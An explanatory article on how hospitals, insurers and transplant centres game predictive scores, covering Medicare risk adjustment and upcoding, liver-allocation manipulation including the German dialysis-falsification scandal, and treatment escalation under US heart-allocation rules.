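# Gaming of Predictive Scores by the Institutions They Govern

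## How predictive scores govern institutions, and how institutions can move them

A predictive score is a number, computed from reported facts, that estimates a risk or an outcome and feeds into a decision. Transplant systems use such scores to rank patients on waiting lists. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses them to reduce payments to some hospitals and to set payments to private insurers. Bank supervisors use them to set how much capital a bank must hold against its loans, and AI developers use test scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release. The institution under supervision very often supplies the inputs to the score, such as a laboratory value, a diagnosis code or a treatment in use. It can then game the score, which means changing it without any matching change in the patient, the loan or the AI model behind it, whether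 or not this breaks a law.

### From a model to a rule

A predictive score begins as a description of past cases. Analysts take records from previous years, which include both the inputs and the outcomes, and fit a statistical model that links the two. No decisions depend on the score at this stage, and the people who filled in the records had no reason to distort them to influence the model. The score begins to govern institutions when a regulator publishes the formula and uses the results to allocate organs or money, or to impose penalties.

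Years can pass between developing a measure and using it for public reporting or payment. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) developed its inpatient and patient-safety indicators in 2002 and 2003 for surveillance and quality improvement. National reporting and payment programmes have since adopted both sets, according to AHRQ's *Quality Indicator Empirical Methods, v2025* (2025). Since October 2012, a statute has required Medicare to pay less to hospitals with too many readmissions, according to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*.

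Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) doubted in *Strategic Classification* that a regulator could keep the formula secret for long, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In matters of public interest, regulation sometimes requires the formula to be published anyway.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Medicare patients. The government controls the formula that sets the insurers' payments, but the insurers report the diagnoses it uses. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement. The government fits its model on people in Traditional Medicare, whose care it pays for directly, and uses their age, sex and diagnoses in one year to predict their later costs. It then applies the formula to the private insurers' members and pays more for those with costlier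 diagnoses.

The chain therefore runs from patient to record to score to decision. Nobody fully controls the patient's condition, though a hospital or transplant centre chooses the treatment and often has some say in which patients it takes. A doctor or coder, usually employed by the institution or under contract to it, records the condition. The regulator controls both the formula and the decision. For example, an insurer can change how many heart failure diagnoses it submits to Medicare, but not what Medicare pays for each one.

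### Four ways to move a score

The most obvious way for an institution to move its score is to change what goes into the record. Falsification means reporting an input that the institution knows to be untrue, such as a laboratory value that no laboratory measured. Upcoding, which is less blatant, means recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, than the patient's condition or ordinary practice would produce. For example, a doctor who examines a frail, thin patient may or may not record malnutrition, and more doctors will record it if doing so benefits the institution.

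In treatment escalation, a medical team starts a treatment partly to raise a score that counts the treatment as a sign of severe illness. The patient receives the treatment and bears any risk it brings. Because the record is accurate, an auditor who compares it with the care given will find nothing wrong.

Selection changes which cases count toward a score, without changing the patients or their records. A surgeon can decline the riskiest cases, a bank can move certain loans out of a portfolio, and a developer can pick the test cases on which its AI model does well. In an old example from employment offices, managers rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

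Genuine improvement moves a score by changing what the score is meant to measure. For example, a hospital has improved if it checks patients' medicines before discharge and fewer patients return as a result. Truthful reporting does not rule out gaming. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used that number in admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books and report the number truthfully, without making the child a better student.

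Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned this intuition into a definition. Let *Y* be the quality that the decision-maker cares about. A response to the rule is improvement if it causes *Y* to rise, and gaming if it changes the prediction and leaves *Y* where it was. For a whole rule they take the average:

improvement = (average *Y* after people respond to the rule) − (average *Y* before)

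If the result is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Because the result is an average, it can be positive even if some of those under the rule game it a good deal.

Their example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, applicants who write more of it to impress the company improve. If good engineers just tend to write such code, the extra contributions are gaming. The applicants do the same thing in both cases, and the company's past data may fit both explanations equally well. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes inputs that cause the outcome from inputs that only stand in for it.

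The definition needs care when a score measures sickness. A hospital wants a low readmission rate, so better care and a better score go together. But a transplant centre seeking an organ for its patient, or an insurer seeking a higher payment, gains when the score makes the patient look sicker. Effective treatment may even lower the patient's priority or the insurer's payment. A real rise in these scores would mean a sicker patient, so the regulator wants the inputs to be accurate.

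### Risk adjustment

Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, and a crude comparison of results would punish those that take the hardest cases. Risk adjustment corrects for this by comparing a hospital's results, or setting an insurer's payment, according to the risk recorded for the people it serves. In AHRQ's method, the expected rate is the one that would follow if the same patients had received care of average quality. The adjusted rate is then:

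adjusted rate = (observed ÷ expected) × rate in the reference population

Suppose a hospital has 300 admissions and 60 readmissions, so its raw readmission rate is 20 per cent, the same as the national rate. The model predicts only 54 readmissions, because the diagnoses on file make these patients look a little healthier than average. The hospital's adjusted rate is therefore 60/54 × 20, or 22.2 per cent, which makes it look worse than average.

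Now suppose that the hospital's coders go back through the charts and add diagnoses until the expected number of readmissions reaches 60. The average predicted risk has to rise only from 18 to 20 per cent. If one more diagnosis adds four percentage points to a patient's predicted risk, the coders can achieve this by adding one diagnosis each for 150 patients. The adjusted rate then falls to 20 per cent, even though the same 60 people have come back to hospital.

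| What the hospital does | Readmissions | Expected | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 54 | 22.2% |
| Records more diagnoses | 60 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Prevents six readmissions | 54 | 54 | 20.0% |
| Turns away ten patients | 54 | 51 | 21.2% |

The last row shows selection, assuming that the model gives each of the ten patients a 30 per cent risk but the hospital's doctors can tell that six of them will return. Selection benefits the hospital only to the extent that it has information the model lacks.

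A regulator who sees only the adjusted rate cannot tell the hospital that recorded more diagnoses from the one that prevented six readmissions. The costs of the two approaches may differ greatly, since preventing readmissions takes nurses, phone calls and follow-up visits, while adding codes takes coders. Risk adjustment thus weakens the incentive to game the score by avoiding sick patients, but it also gives hospitals an incentive to record more diagnoses.

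Actual programmes are more complicated. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, pointed out that the Medicare readmission penalty replaces a hospital's observed count of readmissions with a model's prediction for that hospital. The penalty compares this prediction with the expected number, so recording extra diagnoses can still make the hospital's result look better.

### When a fuller record is a better record

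The second row of the table could also describe a hospital whose patients really were sicker than its old records showed. In that case, 60 was the right expected number, the rate of 22.2 per cent was unfair, and the coders corrected a mistake. Busy doctors leave things out of records, so a hospital that starts to write everything down will look the same from outside as one that has started to upcode.

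According to Zapzalka and colleagues, private insurers in Medicare Advantage make this argument about their own figures, saying that they screen more and visit people at home, and so find conditions that Traditional Medicare would have missed. The researchers tested this using the fact that a false diagnosis has no effect on the body. Suppose a condition adds 20 percentage points to the chance of dying within the year, but people an insurer has labelled with it die at a rate only 15 points above comparable people without the label. If false labels account for the gap, a quarter of the labels are false.

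They applied the method to people who had just switched from Traditional Medicare to a private insurer, so that the previous year's diagnoses came from a setting with no incentive to inflate them. The estimated rate of misreporting was well above zero for two diagnoses that affect payment, one of them malnutrition, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for two that do not. For one of the diagnoses that affect payment, they also examined five insurers separately and found rates significantly above zero at two of them.

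This is good evidence that payment affects what insurers record, but weaker evidence that they lie. The method assumes that a condition is equally deadly under both kinds of coverage after adjusting for age, sex and earlier diagnoses. Screening tends to find mild cases, which kill fewer people, so the method would misclassify a true diagnosis of a mild case as partly false. The absence of this pattern among unpaid diagnoses partly addresses the concern, since general screening should find mild cases of those conditions too. But an insurer that screened mainly for the conditions that raise its payments could still produce the whole pattern with only true diagnoses.

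Such an insurer would still be upcoding, which is why the definition refers to ordinary practice as well as to the patient's condition. If doctors in Traditional Medicare record kidney disease mainly when it is serious, the formula's payment for kidney disease reflects the cost of treating serious cases. An insurer that tests everyone then collects that payment for mild cases too, so it is overpaid even though its records are more accurate than the government's.

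Whether to call this gaming is partly a moral question. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word implies a judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s dominate discussion of the subject, and people often quote both loosely.

In *Whither Now?* (1997), Charles Goodhart recalled his work as an economist at the Bank of England, where he estimated how the demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable in 1970, and the Bank used his work to argue that it could drop direct limits on lending and rely on interest rates. The limits ended in 1971. Within a couple of years, his equation for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, had broken down, while the equation for a narrower measure held up. He noticed that in other countries, too, the equation that failed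 worst was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen to watch.

Goodhart stated the law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original version, in which an "observed statistical regularity" usually breaks down when policymakers put "pressure" on it in order to control something. Goodhart himself called it a "jocular footnote". The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The older version suits predictive scores better, because a fitted link between diagnoses and costs is an observed statistical regularity. It also applies when nobody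 cheats. By Goodhart's account, much of the trouble came from banks that bid hard for deposits once they were free to compete. They wanted market share, and the money figures moved as a side effect.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist writing about the evaluation of social programmes, held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second claim goes beyond Goodhart's sentence. Police departments under pressure to solve more crimes corrupted the indicator by leaving complaints unrecorded. They also let burglars trade confessions to unsolved break-ins for lighter sentences, in some cases probably confessions to crimes they had not committed, which corrupted the justice system itself. Campbell limited his claim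 to the United States, at least at first, and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

Neither law contains a prediction about any particular institution. Campbell's "the more" gives a direction without a quantity, and Goodhart's "pressure" has no unit.

Institutions under the same rule face the same formula, but only some insurers stood out in the Medicare data. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) models this difference by giving each institution its own level of deterrence, in addition to rewards and costs that all of them share. Institutions with the lowest deterrence game most. This lets a regulator rank suspects, but it does not explain why one firm has more scruples, or more fear, than another.

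*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from pushing up a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and above all on how often that gap is enormous. If very large gaps are rare enough, pushing the measure up may still serve the goal. If they are fairly common, the measure tends to be most wrong in the cases with the highest scores, and pushing it further becomes useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the simplifying assumption that the gap is unrelated to the goal, and finds that the conclusion still holds when extreme values of both are rare. A regulator can seldom use these results directly, because gaming itself will often create the extreme gaps, and past data do not contain them.

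Campbell's remarks on Soviet industry suggest which input an institution will change. Factories with targets set by weight made the heaviest nails they could, and factories with targets set by number made the smallest. Managers did whatever raised the measured output with the least effort. Hardt and colleagues build their formal model of gaming on that idea, assigning a manipulation cost to every change of input. For a hospital or an insurer, the easiest input to change will often be a diagnosis code.

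The usual versions of both laws also leave out the regulator's own interests, but Goodhart discussed these in an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation so they can claim success.

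## Liver waiting lists: intensive care beds and false dialysis entries

Before March 2002, national rules in the United States aimed to give livers to the sickest patients first, and they treated intensive care as a sign of severe illness. A patient in intensive care moved ahead of every patient in the same area who was not, however long the others had waited. A patient's ward was one of the easiest inputs for a transplant centre to change, because the centre's own doctors decided whom to admit to intensive care.

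Surgeons performed about 6,000 liver transplants a year while more than 2,000 people died waiting, according to Jason Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010). The best-known abuse was at the University of Illinois programme in Chicago, a city where several centres competed for the same livers. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that some of the programme's intensive care patients spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when word came of a suitable liver. Medicare later fined the university $2 million.

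An unnecessary stay in intensive care is treatment escalation, since the patient occupies the bed, but recording someone as an intensive care patient while they are out dining is closer to falsification.

### What happened when the rule ended

On 1 March 2002 the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the US waiting list, stopped counting intensive care and waiting time and began to rank patients by MELD, a score based on blood tests. Snyder used records of more than 10,000 transplants to compare the year before the change with the year after it. The share of recipients who came to the operation from intensive care fell abruptly, from 24.4 to 13.4 per cent, although the average recipient was slightly sicker after the change.

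Snyder then asked whether rivalry between centres mattered. Most livers stayed in the area where the donor died. Of the country's 50 such areas, 23 had only one transplant centre, which had few patients from other centres to overtake, and the other 27 had between two and six centres. He also calculated MELD scores for patients from before the reform to see how sick the intensive care patients really were.

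| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, one centre in area | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of those patients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of those patients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Before the reform, areas with several transplant centres used intensive care about twice as much as other areas, and their intensive care patients were healthier. This suggests that sicker patients do not explain the higher use. After the reform, most of the difference in use disappeared, and so did the difference in how sick the patients were.

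Each additional centre in an area was associated with a further fall of 3.6 percentage points in intensive care use. The estimate stayed between 3.3 and 4.8 points when Snyder adjusted for local trends and other differences between areas, such as the scarcity of livers. The result for the severity of intensive care patients' illness was less stable and lost statistical significance in one version. Snyder warned against reading the estimates as proof that competition causes gaming, because he had no independent source of variation in the number of centres.

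The gaming seems to have had little effect on who received a liver. If centres had pushed healthy patients past sick ones, the average recipient in competitive areas should have become sicker after the reform, relative to recipients elsewhere. Snyder found no sign of this, and his estimates ruled out a rise of more than about 0.7 MELD points per additional centre. He concluded that rival centres had each moved their own sickest patients into intensive care, so their efforts largely cancelled out. A centre that didn't do the same would have lost livers to its neighbours. The averages do not rule out injustices to individual patients, and the unneeded intensive care was itself wasteful.

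### MELD and the dialysis rule

MELD stands for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. It estimates how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant, and its original formula uses three blood values:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails to clear it. The INR (international normalised ratio) measures how slowly the blood clots, and rises when the liver makes too few clotting proteins. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Bilirubin and creatinine are measured in milligrams per decilitre. "ln" is the natural logarithm, so doubling a value adds the same number of points whatever the starting level, which for creatinine is 6.6 points.

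The score runs from 6 to 40. A patient's chance of dying within three months rises from 1 per cent at a score of 6 to 98 per cent at a score of 40, according to *BGH 5 StR 20/16* (2017), a judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Take a patient with bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and creatinine of 1:

3.78 × 1.10 + 11.2 × 0.41 + 9.57 × 0 + 6.43 ≈ 15

Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which makes failing kidneys look healthy. The rules therefore ignore the measured value for dialysis patients. In Germany, they set creatinine to 4, the highest value the formula accepts, for patients who had two dialysis sessions in the week before the blood test. For the patient above, this raises the third term from 0 to 13.3 and the score from 15 to 28.

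The centre would have to report a bilirubin of about 100 instead of 3 to gain as much from bilirubin alone. The gain from a dialysis entry is also largest for patients whose kidneys work well. Someone whose creatinine is already 2 gains only half as much.

Snyder considered blood tests much harder to manipulate than the old criteria. This is plausible for the measured values, but the dialysis rule allowed a centre to override one of the three values by reporting that a patient had received dialysis.

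### The German scandal

Germany gets most of its donor livers through Eurotransplant, a Dutch foundation that allocates organs in eight countries. Eurotransplant lists the suitable patients for each liver. The MELD score sets their order, except for emergencies and patients who need several organs. Eurotransplant has to follow that order even if a patient lower down clearly needs the liver more. It relied on the transplant centres for the data.

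The case began when an anonymous caller told the German Organ Transplantation Foundation (DSO), which coordinates donation, about practices at Göttingen university hospital. The foundation alerted an audit commission at the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer), and the national press took up the story in 2012. In *A revealing scandal*, Rehsmann (2023) reports that 75 per cent of the Göttingen cases examined involved falsified records. Staff had reported dialysis that never took place. They had also listed patients whose tumours exceeded the permitted limits, or who had not abstained from alcohol for the required six months.

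In *The Silence of Organizations*, Zeier (2021) recalls that rumours of manipulation had circulated at the German transplant society's annual meetings for a year or two.

Doctors at hospitals in Regensburg and Munich had also manipulated data to make patients look sicker. In Leipzig, staff had wrongly registered 38 liver patients as on dialysis. *German transplant group fights to regain public trust* (Stafford, 2013) dates the Leipzig manipulation to 2010–2012 and reports that prosecutors were investigating two senior doctors there.

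The Medical Association's commission reviewed every transplant programme in the country and found manipulation in three liver programmes besides Göttingen's. In one of them, 32 per cent of the cases it examined were affected. It also found irregularities in heart and lung programmes. False dialysis entries would still be violations today, but the commission's totals also include many breaches of the alcohol rule, which the courts later rejected and the Medical Association relaxed. Rehsmann points out that a significant number of the violations might no longer count as violations.

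The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell 13 per cent, from 1,200 in 2011 to 1,046 in 2012, the lowest number since 2002. The annual figures understate any effect of the scandal, since the news broke only in the summer of 2012. Between the first quarter of 2012 and the first quarter of 2013, the number of donors fell 18 per cent, from 281 to 230. Officials at the DSO mainly blamed the scandals, but in 2011 an anonymous email, apparently from an employee, had accused the foundation of poor management that held donation down. The timing makes lost trust a likely cause, though the figures cannot show how much of the fall it explains.

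### Why some centres falsified and others did not

Zeier, who heads the kidney department at Heidelberg's university hospital, considers the shortage of organs the most important cause of the manipulation. Doctors who look after dying patients every day are under great pressure to find them a liver, and he expects the risk of manipulation would vanish if there were enough organs. He may well be right, but every German centre faced the shortage and most did not falsify records, so the shortage explains why doctors were tempted better than it explains why only some gave in.

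The same is true of weak outside control. Zeier writes that no external control system existed before 2012, which is slightly too strong, since the audit commission already existed and received the DSO's report. But it did not yet have its mandate to visit every centre regularly without prior suspicion. Treating doctors could enter data in Eurotransplant's database themselves, and few people outside the programme knew enough to spot a false entry.

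Competition and hierarchy differed more from one hospital to the next. A transplant surgeon at one of the hospitals involved told Rehsmann that its board had pushed for more operations and recruited a new surgeon to deliver them. Liver transplants there rose from 47 to 85 a year. He said that colleagues elsewhere always asked how many transplants he had done, never how many patients had survived. He was recalling these events after investigators had cleared him, and he had reason to blame the board and the newcomers. His account gets some support from sociologists who compared the hospitals and found manipulation only at centres already in good standing, and none at those struggling to reach the minimum number of transplants.

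According to research that Zeier cites, employees in the centres tended to follow the head of department rather than the official guidelines. When programme leaders entered the data themselves, other staff did not dare to report what they saw, and hospitals had no internal ombudsman they could have told. Under these conditions, one would expect a report to come by anonymous telephone call.

Money explains less of the manipulation. Zeier says that financial benefits for doctors or hospitals were usually impossible to demonstrate, and that payments for a transplant barely cover its cost. Rehsmann mentions rare financial incentives tied to the number of transplants, including in Göttingen. But the trial court there found no sign that the surgeon had taken improper payments from anyone, and it did not establish that he mainly wanted to improve his reputation by raising his already high number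 of operations. Courts may miss motives, but his patients were all in urgent danger, and wanting to save them would have been motive enough. If that was his motive, removing the financial reward for transplants would have left much of the incentive in place.

### The acquittal

In 2013 prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter and three of bodily harm resulting in death. The regional court acquitted him in May 2015. Prosecutors appealed on eight of the attempted manslaughter counts, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal on 28 June 2017.

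Two of the eight counts concerned patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis whom he had put on the waiting list before they had abstained for six months. The judges found no medical justification for the Medical Association's strict rule excluding such patients. The Association had therefore exceeded its legal authority, which covers only the state of medical knowledge, and breaking the rule could not by itself amount to attempted manslaughter.

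In the other six cases, the courts found that the surgeon had arranged for false dialysis reports to Eurotransplant. The difficulty was intent, which required him to have believed that a patient who was overtaken on the list would almost certainly have lived longer with that liver, and to have accepted that patient's death. He said that patients with high scores received more than enough offers, so he had trusted that the next person on the list would get another liver in time. The trial court believed him, and the higher court found no legal error in that. It also held that he could not have foreseen how the allocation would unfold for patients further down the list.

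Some figures in the judgment fit his account. Between October 2008 and October 2011, about 35 per cent of the livers allocated in Germany went through an accelerated procedure, which Eurotransplant used after centres had turned an organ down. Centres had refused these livers more than seven times on average. But surgeons could refuse a liver because of its poor quality.

A false entry harms whoever would otherwise have received the liver. That person may get another liver a week later, may die during the operation, or may have been too sick to survive anyway. Prosecutors can seldom prove what would have happened, which made homicide law a weak deterrent. Falsifying the data was not itself an offence when the surgeon did it.

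### The new law and the audits

In 2013, parliament added section 19(2a) to the Transplantation Act, so prosecutors no longer need to show that anyone died. Anyone who records or transmits a false state of health to favour a patient on the waiting list now faces up to two years in prison, according to a joint statement by the Bundesärztekammer (2017) and the health authorities.

Hospitals also moved the decision about who joins the list from a single doctor to a committee that includes doctors not involved in the patient's care. According to Zeier, treating doctors can no longer access Eurotransplant's database, and in most centres only transplant coordinators enter the data. Since November 2012 a confidential office has taken reports of irregularities, including anonymous ones.

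The audit commission has to visit every transplant centre at least once every three years, whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. The centre knows the date in advance. A team, usually two medical experts and a lawyer, compares a sample of patient files with what the centre reported. If the auditors suspect a crime, their report goes to prosecutors.

The latest results are in the Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* (2025), which mainly covers transplants from 2019 to 2021. At 13 liver programmes, auditors checked 289 of 1,366 transplants and found no evidence of systematic manipulation. The results table lists no violations at any programme, but it counts only manipulation or systematic breaches that led to a report to prosecutors. The text also describes serious failures to check abstinence from alcohol and to hold proper committee meetings. At one liver programme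 the failures looked systematic, and the auditors extended their review there to August 2024.

The audit samples are large enough to detect falsification on the scale seen at Göttingen. Auditors typically read about 20 liver files per programme. If a third of a programme's entries were false, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them less than once in a thousand times. If one entry in twenty were false, it would miss them about a third of the time. The clean results are therefore good evidence that falsification on the old scale has stopped, at least up to 2021, but weaker evidence about occasional false entries. They cannot show which reform had the most effect, because the new offence, the committees and the audits all began at almost the same time.

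Some ways of influencing the score remain legal. Liver specialists told Rehsmann that they plan the treatment of tumours around the transplant criteria, because a patient gets extra points for a single tumour of two to five centimetres, or for up to three tumours smaller than three centimetres. A patient whose tumour shrinks too far can lose those points. They also said that for some patients with end-stage liver disease, it may be better not to treat kidney failure at once. The creatinine value in such a patient's file is accurate, and the failing kidneys raise the chance of a transplant.

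## Heart waiting lists: treatments that raise a patient's priority

In 2002 the US liver list began ranking patients by blood tests instead of treatments, but the heart list still ranks adults largely by the treatment they are receiving. It has no formula like MELD. Each candidate has one of six statuses, which work as a coarse score, with Status 1 the most urgent. The treatments that count are mainly devices and drugs, and the doctors who report them also choose them. According to Khazanie and Drazner (2019), in *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy*, the network that runs the list considered the available data inadequate for a score based on test results when it drew up this system.

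### The six statuses

In October 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national allocation rules, replaced three broader tiers with the six statuses. Patients in the old top tier, 1A, had widely varying chances of dying on the list. In *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing Heart Transplantation Policy*, Quader, Patel and colleagues (2025) blame this variation on loose definitions of severe illness, which let priority depend on the treatment a patient received even if the patient did not need it.

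The new rules still based priority on treatments but ranked them more finely. For some treatments, they also required measurements showing cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working. The table gives the usual route to each status, with transplant counts from Colvin, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*.

| Status | Typical route | Adult transplants, 2020 | Adult transplants, 2024 |
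|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body | 264 | 694 |
| 2 | Balloon pump or another temporary heart pump | 1,435 | 2,277 |
| 3 | Heart drugs at a high dose or in combination, with monitoring | 588 | 418 |
| 4 | Long-term implanted heart pump, without complications | 737 | 490 |
| 5 | Need for a second organ | 46 | 40 |
| 6 | All other candidates | 168 | 208 |

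A balloon pump sits in the aorta, the body's main artery, and helps the heart by inflating and deflating. Inotropes are drugs, given through a vein, that help the heart muscle contract. If doctors use a pump only when drugs have failed, its use is a sign of severe illness and may reflect what the doctor saw at the bedside that no form records.

OPTN's committee had data to support this reasoning. In 2016 it found that candidates with balloon pumps died on the waiting list about as often as candidates with the other devices it planned to put in Status 2, according to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023). But under the old tiers, a balloon pump and closely monitored inotropes both led to tier 1A, as a table of the old and new criteria in the 2026 review *Heart Transplantation* shows, so choosing the pump over those drugs didn't raise a patient's priority.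 The death rates therefore came from a period when doctors had less reason to use a pump to move a patient up the list.

The new rules created that reason. Khazanie and Drazner describe a patient with systolic blood pressure below 90, high pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs, and a cardiac index of 1.7 (litres of blood the heart pumps per minute, per square metre of body surface). Some doctors would put in a balloon pump, which gives the patient Status 2, while others would start inotropes, which gives Status 3.

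People who commented on the draft rules in 2016 foresaw the problem and pointed out that a balloon pump is easier to insert than devices that would earn a lower status. The committee tightened the criteria for the pump in response, but left it in Status 2.

### How centres responded

Within months of the new heart allocation policy, centres were listing more candidates on ECMO and balloon pumps, and fewer on inotropes, than past practice predicted (Chung, Anderson and colleagues, *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy on the Treatment of Candidates*, 2020). In *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, Ran, Chung and colleagues compared candidates listed from December 2018 to February 2020 with those listed in the same months two years earlier. Going by earlier practice, about 6 per cent of candidates should have entered at Status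 1 or 2, but centres listed more than 25 per cent there.

A sudden influx of sicker patients is unlikely to explain the gap. The number of new candidates hardly changed, and Quader and colleagues report no significant change in the overall severity of their illness.

Treatment at the time of transplant shifted just as sharply. Colvin and colleagues report that patients supported by ECMO alone or a balloon pump alone received 8.8 per cent of transplants in 2017 and 33.1 per cent in 2019. Estimates of balloon pump use depend on which patients are counted. Among patients bridged to transplant, meaning supported until a heart arrived, use rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. Carmack gives a rise from 13 to nearly 40 per cent, which seems too high for all adult recipients, since the registry's peak of 952 recipients with balloon pumps, in 2021, is about 28 per cent of the total.

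In the year after the change, doctors at US transplant centres used temporary devices in 42.6 per cent of admissions for cardiogenic shock caused by worsening heart failure, up from 25.4 per cent. In cardiac intensive care units at hospitals with no stake in the US list, the share stayed at about 24 per cent. The samples are small, with 122 admissions to the transplant centres after the change and 83 to the other units. Still, a general shift in medical opinion in favour of the devices should have raised their use in both groups.

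Ran and colleagues used a statistical model to separate each centre's influence from that of its patients. Most centres listed more candidates as urgent than their patients' characteristics predicted, but some exceeded the prediction by far more than others. Every centre faced the same rule and the model allowed for recorded differences in illness, so this variation is evidence about doctors' choices, though weaker evidence about their motives. A centre may stand out because its doctors sincerely believe in early use of pumps, or because its patients are sicker in ways the registry does not record.

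### Exception requests

A centre can also request an exception for a patient who does not meet the criteria for a higher status, arguing that the patient's risk of death and likely benefit from a transplant are similar to those of patients who do. OPTN's *Amend Status Extension Requirements in Adult Heart Allocation Policy* explains that a review board of doctors from other centres rules on the request only after the patient has been given the higher status.

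One aim of the 2018 reform was to make such requests rarer. *Increase in Exception and Extension Requests for Higher-Urgency Patients* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) compared equal periods before and after the reform, with more than 10,000 candidates in each. The share listed by exception rose from 1.7 to 13.8 per cent. A fuller paper by the same group, *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes*, left out candidates who needed more than one organ and counted only each person's first listing. On that basis, the share listed by exception rose from 3.4 to 17.8 per cent, and their share of transplants rose from 10.0 to 32.3 per cent.

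The boards approved 95.7 per cent of the initial requests. They declined 184, but 22.8 per cent of those patients had already received a heart at the status their centre had requested.

The use of exceptions continued to grow. According to OPTN (2025), by July 2025 exceptions rather than the published criteria decided more than 60 per cent of assignments to Status 1 and more than half of those to Status 2, the two highest priority levels, with wide differences between programmes.

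High approval rates alone do not show that the requests were unjustified. Patients listed by exception had weaker hearts, on average, after 2018 than before. At Status 2, where exceptions were most common, they died or became too sick for a transplant about as often as patients who met the criteria. Golbus and colleagues conclude that less sick patients did not account for the increase in exceptions. However, by then many of the patients who met the Status 2 criteria had balloon pumps, and their own urgency was in doubt.

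At Status 1, patients listed by exception had a 40 per cent lower risk of death or deterioration than those who met the criteria. Either centres used exceptions for healthier patients, or those who met the criteria fared worse because so many of them were on ECMO. The researchers could not tell which, because the registry does not record why centres request exceptions.

### Gaming or advocacy

Doctors disagree about whether to call this gaming. One argument that it is gaming is that treatment changed when the priorities did, and mainly where the priorities mattered. Another is that some of the patients who apparently received balloon pumps had restrictive or hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle is stiff or too thick and the pumps generally do little. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* looked at people with these diseases or congenital heart disease and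 found that most entered the list at Status 4 and tended to be at Status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. When a treatment has little medical benefit for a patient, it is more likely to have been given to raise the patient's priority.

Centres have their own reasons to want more transplants. Khazanie and Drazner write that transplant doctors often greet one another by asking how many they have done this year, and the surgeon in the German liver scandal recalled a similar habit. Khazanie and Drazner add that one unexpected death affects a small programme's results more than a large one's, and can lead the small programme to lose insurance contracts or even close.

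The practice can be defended by the doctor's duty to the individual patient, who may die within weeks. The pump is an accepted treatment for shock, and the Status 2 that comes with it may bring a heart within days. A doctor who reads the rules strictly while colleagues elsewhere do not puts his or her own patients behind theirs. Liver centres faced the same pressure when being in intensive care gave patients priority. On this view, the committee tied priority for a heart to the device, and doctors would have failed their patients by not using it.

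Khazanie and Drazner reject the label "gaming" as unfair to doctors with a real ethical obligation, and "patient advocacy" as inadequate because doctors also owe something to patients at other centres. Drazner sat on the national committee for heart and lung transplants from 2014 to 2017, while it was writing the new rules.

After the 2018 change, a transplant team at the Mayo Clinic in Florida revised its strategy "to optimize support and shorten wait times", by its own account in *Percutaneous Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support as a Bridge to Heart Transplantation* (Goswami, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025). It used the Impella, a small pump that doctors thread through an artery into the heart, for patients in whom treatment with an inotrope had already failed. These patients were very sick, and the team was open about its reasons, but this was still treatment escalation because shortening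 the wait was part of the purpose. A patient can therefore need the pump and also receive it partly to shorten the wait.

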